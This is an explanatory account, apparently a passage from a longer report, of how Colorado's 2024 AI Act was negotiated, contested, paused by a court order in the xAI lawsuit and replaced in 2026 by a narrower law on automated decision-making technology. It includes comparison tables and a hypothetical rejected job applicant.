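Rodriguez introduced the bill on April 10, 2024, four weeks before the session ended. Democratic Representatives Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel were its prime sponsors in the House. Axios found that 48 companies and organizations were lobbying on the bill by April 22, most of them opposed or asking for changes. Rodriguez was used to such opposition, and said at a news conference with legislators from other states, "Every bill we run is going to end the world as we know it."

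Rodriguez rewrote much of the bill in the week of its first hearing, to keep up with changes in Connecticut. At the April 24 hearing, a group of students supported it. Everyone else who testified wanted the Senate Judiciary Committee to amend or kill it, according to The Sum and Substance's *Legislators give first nod to precedent-setting artificial intelligence regulation bill* (2024). The Colorado Chamber of Commerce and the governor's technology office suggested a task force instead. The Colorado AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, opposed the bill because it relied on companies to report their own failures. The committee's three Democrats outvoted its two Republicans to advance the bill.

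After the hearing, the bill lost its rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and its requirement to mark AI-generated images and video. Its start date also moved, from July 2025 in the first version to February 1, 2026 in the final text. "Is this bill everything I wanted? No," Rodriguez told the Senate on May 3, before it passed the bill 23–11.

Meanwhile, the plan to pass matching state laws was failing. Connecticut's Senate passed Maroney's bill on April 24, but Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it and it died in the House. Rodriguez chose to go ahead alone rather than drop his own bill. The Colorado House passed it 41–22 on May 8, the last day of the session, with about six Democrats voting no. The Senate accepted the House's changes and passed the final version 28–7 the same day.

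Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, was among those that wanted a veto. Polis signed the bill on May 17 "with reservations". In a letter quoted in The Sum and Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024), he warned of a "complex compliance regime" and said that different rules in each state could hold back innovation. He hoped Congress would act, and asked lawmakers to improve the law before it took effect. Rodriguez said in 2026 that the signature had surprised him and he still did not know whether it was "a gift or a curse".

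### How closely the AI law followed the privacy law

At the April hearing, Rodriguez compared the AI bill with his privacy law. He recalled that critics had said the privacy law went too far or not far enough, and that only two states had passed one before Colorado. He said the AI bill was likewise an attempt to "set the groundwork". The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that the privacy law took three years to develop, including a year in which the attorney general's office worked out the rules.

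| | Colorado Privacy Act | Colorado AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Written assessments | For uses of data with a heightened risk of harm | For high-risk AI systems |
| Individual rights | Opt out; see, correct, delete or copy data | Notice, explanation, correction, appeal |
| Relief for small companies | Applies only above a certain number of consumers | Some duties waived for small deployers |
| Enforcement | Attorney general and district attorneys | Attorney general |
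| Prime sponsors | Two Democrats, two Republicans | Three Democrats |
| Introduction to final vote | 81 days | 28 days |
| Signing to effective date | Almost 24 months | About 20 months, as enacted |

The Colorado Privacy Act and the Colorado AI Act both rely on companies to assess their own risks, give people some control over their data and rule out private lawsuits. They differ mainly in how they treat small companies, how much time went into them and how much agreement they had.

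In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), Weiser, a Democrat, said the AI bill had moved quickly and, unlike the privacy law, "would have benefited from a more fulsome process for reflection and feedback". He was right about the speed, as the dates show. He also praised the privacy law for exempting smaller companies. He had been more positive about the AI act a year earlier, when he said in the sponsors' press release, Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), that it set "a new standard for AI governance".

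Rodriguez responded in 2024 that the attorney general would spend the following months writing rules, which would do the work of a task force. This was only partly true. The attorney general could specify what an impact assessment had to contain, for example, but only the legislature could rewrite the statute to exempt startups that developed AI.

The other dispute was over who had influenced the text. The software trade group BSA (2024) supported much of the bill's approach and asked the Senate Judiciary Committee to keep it aligned with Connecticut's. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, told the same committee that industry had shaped the Connecticut bill far more than consumer and worker groups had. It pointed out that Connecticut's working group had four industry representatives and none from unions or civil rights groups, and that key passages matched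 almost word for word a model bill from Workday, a maker of human resources software. Maroney denied promoting industry-written bills and noted that industry was spending money to defeat them.

Industry and advocacy groups each got part of what they wanted in the final text. BSA got the rules on general-purpose models removed, but not the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. The Center for Democracy & Technology did not get private lawsuits or independent assessments, but it did get a broader definition of "substantial factor", explanations for people who received adverse decisions, and plain-language notices sent directly to consumers. Some of these changes may have come from Connecticut's amendments rather than the center's testimony. Both the center and the AFL-CIO's representative praised the law in the sponsors' press release, although the AFL-CIO had opposed the bill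 in April.

Rodriguez said on the podcast that he had consulted the tech industry "pretty aggressively". Ruthie Barko of TechNet, an industry group, confirmed that she and other leaders had worked with the sponsors throughout and won some improvements. But a week after Polis signed the bill, business groups complained in AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024) that the "overwhelming majority" of their concerns "remain unaddressed".

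He conceded that he had probably not done enough work with small firms and startups. Several startup founders had testified at the April hearing, and more than 100 business owners told him in a letter that the bill would put "untenable burdens" on Colorado companies, particularly startups, according to Government Technology. By then he was working from a text that legislators had negotiated across several states, and he had only days left to change it.

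## Revising and replacing the AI law

In June 2024, about a month after Polis signed the Colorado AI Act, he, Rodriguez and Weiser published an open letter promising to revise it and "minimize unintended consequences". Rodriguez needed three attempts over the next two years to change the law.

### The June 2024 letter and Senate Bill 25-318

Colorado businesses had complained that the act defined AI too broadly and that its disclosure rules could cost jobs and make it harder to raise capital. According to Colorado Politics, the letter listed five areas for improvement:

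- matching the definition of AI to a federal one and to those of other states with large technology sectors
- regulating developers of high-risk systems instead of small businesses that use other companies' software
- relying on ordinary enforcement by the attorney general instead of making companies disclose problems themselves
- tying the right of appeal to the state's power to investigate discrimination
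- finding other ways to welcome innovation while preventing discrimination

A task force created by the legislature then made recommendations. During the 2025 session Rodriguez met with technology companies, civil rights groups and chambers of commerce twice a week, later three times. He thought his draft covered 90% of what Polis wanted. But investors and developers could not agree with civil rights groups on the rest, so he made "an executive decision" and introduced Senate Bill 25-318 shortly before the session ended on May 7.

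The bill would have exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees. Larger deployers could have written their own impact assessments, hired someone to write them or used the developer's. The bill would also have narrowed the right of appeal, and Rodriguez said the attorney general could not pursue a company that had caused harm unintentionally and fixed it.

Technology companies wanted Rodriguez to exclude deployers and drop employment from the law. He refused both, and he called some of those who wanted a full repeal "agents of chaos". Chris Erickson, co-founder of the Colorado venture capital firm Range Ventures, said a company that used AI only to screen résumés would need a risk management system it might not be able to build. He also asked whether national employers would still hire remote workers in Colorado. School groups feared costs "simply for using everyday software", and public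 colleges warned that the law could hold back research. Both said they had been left out of the talks. Rodriguez said they had never brought their concerns to him.

The most damaging criticism came from Weiser, who would have to enforce the law. He told the Senate business committee on May 5 that the bill was "inadequate" and asked for a one-year delay. He suggested that deployers disclose their use of AI but leave impact assessments to developers, with an exemption for startups. He said policing so many deployers would create a "massive enforcement challenge" for his office.

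Rodriguez maintained that his bill "does what was asked for". That claim is hard to reconcile with the letter he had signed, which proposed moving the burden from deployers to developers. The bill, which failed, made assessments easier for deployers but still required them.

### The August 2025 special session

Rodriguez gave up much more at the special session that August. On the Regulatory Oversight Podcast, he said he had wanted to reduce the law to "pure disclosures and a right to correct". That would have removed impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care.

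This version failed over who would pay when an AI system discriminated. The proposal included joint and several liability, which lets an injured person collect all the damages from any party at fault. Suppose a court awards a rejected job applicant $100,000 and finds the software company, which has gone bankrupt, 70% responsible and the employer 30%. Under joint and several liability, the applicant could collect the full amount from the employer. If each company owed only its share, she would get $30,000. Liz Peetz, a Comcast vice president who took part in the later negotiations, said consumer groups and businesses were far apart on the issue.

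Lawmakers settled for moving the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Rodriguez said some companies were ready for February and others were not, and that the delay gave the legislature another session to find an answer.

He had not yet accepted that the 2024 act would have to be replaced. On the podcast he said that if he "got really lucky" he would not have to change anything, though he expected to clarify how the act treated banks' fraud detection and which decisions it covered. He blamed lawyers for some of the alarm. A lawyer had told one task force member, who photographed medical equipment for a website, that the act applied because it mentioned health care. Rodriguez told the photographer that it did not apply.

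### Pressure from Washington

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against what the administration regarded as excessive state regulation of AI. Rodriguez had recorded the podcast while Trump was still considering the order. News reports said that a draft would set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and restrict some federal funds for states with "onerous" ones. "It's like my bill requires a risk assessment. Is that onerous?" Rodriguez asked. He expected the word's meaning to change with every administration.

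Rodriguez said he would welcome a federal AI law if it was "a floor versus a ceiling", meaning states could add stronger protections. He opposed a moratorium on state laws because Congress would then have "no incentive" to act unless something went badly wrong. He pointed to privacy, where Congress had repeatedly failed to pass a general law because its members could not agree whether to override state laws.

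That history supports his doubts about Congress. His answer to the complaint about conflicting state laws is weaker. He said companies tend to follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, as they did with cookie notices on websites. But that can let one state's legislature set policy for the whole country, which is part of what opponents of state AI laws object to.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued in federal court on April 9, 2026 to block the Colorado AI Act. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) lists the suit's grounds as free speech, due process, equal protection and the constitutional limits on states' power to burden interstate commerce. xAI argued that the rules on algorithmic discrimination would force developers to change their models' outputs to fit the state's views. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, in its first attempt to overturn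 a state AI law since the executive order.

Both objected that the act required companies to guard against discrimination but allowed them to use AI to increase diversity. They called this "state-enforced orthodoxy", according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Rodriguez thought the suit had no merit and expected courts to uphold states' right to regulate AI.

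### Who suspended enforcement

On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted a joint request from Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department to pause enforcement while lawmakers worked on a new bill. Colorado Newsline reported that Weiser had agreed to suspend enforcement, while The Sum and Substance reported that a federal court had halted it. The court record supports both accounts.

Chung did not rule on whether the act was constitutional. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) gives these terms:

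- Weiser may not investigate or penalize violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, an order that would block the law while the case continues.
- The ban also covers any law passed that session to replace or amend the 2024 act.
- xAI must make its request within 28 days after the state adopts final rules.

The order does not limit the ban to xAI, so other companies benefit too. However, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, described the agreement as protecting xAI.

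### The working group and the new bill

Polis had convened a new working group after the special session, on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. He hired Berrick Abramson of Confluence Strategies as facilitator. The members, who included business and consumer representatives, met weekly, mostly in private. In March 2026, Polis released the Colorado AI Policy Work Group's draft bill, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026).

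Rodriguez introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on May 1, twelve days before the session ended, with Senate President James Coleman as the other prime sponsor. Woodruff (2026), in *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*, called it virtually identical to the March draft except for the right to cure, which in the draft gave companies up to 90 days to fix an alleged violation. Rodriguez cut this to 60 days and added an expiry date because he considered the longer version a "get-out-of-jail-free card". He argued that by 2030, companies that build this technology should know whether they are giving people a notice.

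The Senate business committee approved the bill 5–0 on May 5. It passed the Senate that week and the House on May 9, according to Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on May 14, the day after the session ended. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reported broad bipartisan support for the bill. Cleave Simpson, the Senate's Republican leader, co-sponsored it.

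Rodriguez told the committee that the Trump administration had "decided to go a different direction on regulating AI", and presented the bill as a response to that. But he also said he had not written it to satisfy federal concerns. xAI's lawsuit probably had little effect on the bill's content, because the working group finished its draft before the company sued. The suit may have made lawmakers more anxious to pass something.

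### What the 2026 replacement law requires

The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, risk management programs and impact assessments, as Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026) explains. It applies to "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score or recommendation, used in decisions about individuals. The output must also "materially influence" a consequential decision, which means it must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome.

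The list of consequential decisions is close to the 2024 list but omits legal services. Health care providers and insurers covered by federal health privacy law are exempt from most of the law, except when they hire. General-purpose chatbots are exempt if nobody markets or sets them up for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. A separate 2026 law, House Bill 26-1263, requires chatbot operators to tell users that they are talking to AI.

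The replacement law has no exemption based on company size. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, contrasts this with California's rules on automated decisions, which exclude many smaller businesses. Small deployers in Colorado also lost the partial exemption that the 2024 act offered them, although it mostly covered duties that the new law removed for everyone.

### A rejected job applicant under both laws

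Suppose a nurse applies for a job at the Denver hospital with 500 employees that buys a résumé-screening tool. The tool gives her a low score, and a recruiter who relies on the score rejects her. The table compares what the hospital would have owed her under the 2024 act with what it owes under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which covers decisions made from January 1, 2027.

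| Stage | Colorado AI Act | 2026 replacement law |
|---|---|---|
| Before she applies | Assess the tool and check it for discrimination every year | No assessment or check |
| Before the decision | Tell her about the tool | Tell her about the tool; a prominent public notice is enough |
| After the rejection | Give the main reasons, the tool's contribution, and the type and source of the data | Within 30 days, describe the decision and the tool's role; give the tool's name and the types and sources of data on request |
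| If the data is wrong | Let her correct it | Let her correct it, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| If she objects | Offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| If the tool discriminates | Report it to the attorney general | No duty to report it |

If the tool misread her employment dates and recorded two years of experience instead of ten, both laws would help her. Under the new law, she can correct the dates and ask for a person to review her application again. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, and must consider the relevant evidence rather than simply defer to the score.

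Now suppose the dates are right, but the tool marks down gaps in employment and so rejects more women who took time off to raise children. The new law is much weaker here. The applicant has no factual error to correct, and the hospital never had to look for the pattern. Under the 2024 act, the hospital's annual check might have found the problem before she applied. A human reviewer may still give her the job, but would have no reason to notice what had happened to other women.

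She could sue for discrimination under existing law in either case. The 2026 law makes clear that the software company can be liable as well as the hospital if the hospital used the tool as the company intended. A court would divide the fault between them, and neither could use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. The law creates no new joint and several liability, the issue that had defeated the special-session bill. Rodriguez told The Sum and Substance in *Rodriguez introduces new AI bill, drawing kudos from business and consumer groups* (2026) that the liability rules would encourage companies to test their products anyway. That depends on applicants suing, and a single applicant will rarely have the data to show a pattern.

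She also cannot sue over a missing notice, because only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. If the attorney general considers the failure fixable, the hospital first gets 60 days to correct it. The attorney general can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations, and the right to correct violations expires on January 1, 2030.

### "Not happy"

Rodriguez told the committee on May 5, "It's not as comprehensive, and I am not happy with that." He said the bill was "whittled down to no testing, no requirements" and that people would just be told that an automated system had made a decision. He exaggerated, since the bill also provided for corrections and human review, but he was right that it didn't require testing.

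He was more positive elsewhere. On a podcast produced by the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, he said he felt "comfortable" because nobody had got everything they wanted. After the Senate vote, he said the bill struck "an appropriate balance" and that people "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision", according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The 2024 act expressly required deployers to give the main reasons for a decision, while the new law leaves much of the detail to the attorney general's rules.

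He told the committee that the 2024 act could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" technology companies were spending to influence AI policy. He said lawmakers could have used the money to build a new wing of the Capitol, "our own ballroom". Woodruff's account of his remarks includes no figure. Axios' 2024 count of the groups lobbying on the original bill shows wide interest but not how much they spent. Lobbying disclosures could show how much the companies spent, but not whether the spending changed the result.

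Industry spending is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Polis had wanted changes since the day he signed the act, Weiser called it "problematic", and schools and colleges with no AI products to sell opposed parts of it. Rodriguez had conceded that he had not worked enough with small companies. Industry spending may well have kept up the pressure for two years, but the act had also lost the support of Polis and Weiser, the two Democrats who mattered most to its survival.

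### Was it a fair compromise?

People who had negotiated the draft thought so. Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative said that "tradeoffs and concessions were made on all sides" and warned lawmakers not to upset the balance. Loren Furman, the chamber's president, said the group had proved that the right people could solve a complex problem. Peetz said everybody "got a little something". Her comment appeared in The Sum and Substance, a publication of the chamber, which took part in the talks, so Fox's testimony is better evidence that consumer groups accepted the deal.

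The Colorado General Assembly's record of the hearing, *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), lists the ACLU of Colorado, a disability rights coalition, the Colorado Technology Association, and hospital and school groups as supporters. Nobody testified in outright opposition, but Consumer Reports, Towards Justice, a communications workers' union, a Boulder labor council, the credit data industry and Furman all asked for amendments. The compromise had support from both sides, but some worker and consumer advocates wanted more than their counterparts in the working group had accepted.

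### The attorney general's rules

The legislature told Weiser to adopt rules on notices, corrections and human review by January 1, 2027. His office took informal comments until July 13 and published a draft on August 11, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page.

The draft offered two tests for whether a tool "materially influences" a decision. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) pointed out that the choice between them would determine whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools. Weiser chose one in a revised draft dated October 6. Under that test, the state presumes that a tool influenced a decision if its output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed the output, and the result was consistent with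 it. In the nurse's case, a low score followed by a rejection would be enough. The hospital could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the recruiter had independently reviewed substantial information about her.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A careful recruiter who happens to agree with the tool would indeed trigger it, and this will make many employers keep records of how they decide. But the hospital knows what its recruiter did and the nurse does not, so it makes sense for the hospital to supply the evidence.

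Crenshaw also opposed requirements to name each source of personal data and to show people their scores, which the chamber said could expose trade secrets. The chamber wanted at least 12 months to comply after the rules became final. Weiser's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. At the public hearing on October 26, technology and banking groups also complained about the short timetable, Law360 reported in *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

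Consumer advocates wanted stricter rules. EPIC, a privacy group, filed joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. They called the draft a positive step but listed provisions deployers could use to avoid responsibility. EPIC's lawyer, Kara Williams, made the same point at the hearing.

As of November 20, the start date was still January 1, according to Zweifel-Keegan. Companies will have to comply from then on, but the April court order protects them from enforcement. If Weiser adopts the final rules on December 31, for example, xAI will have until January 28 to ask for an injunction, and the attorney general cannot act on any violation that occurs before the court's ruling or within 14 days after it.
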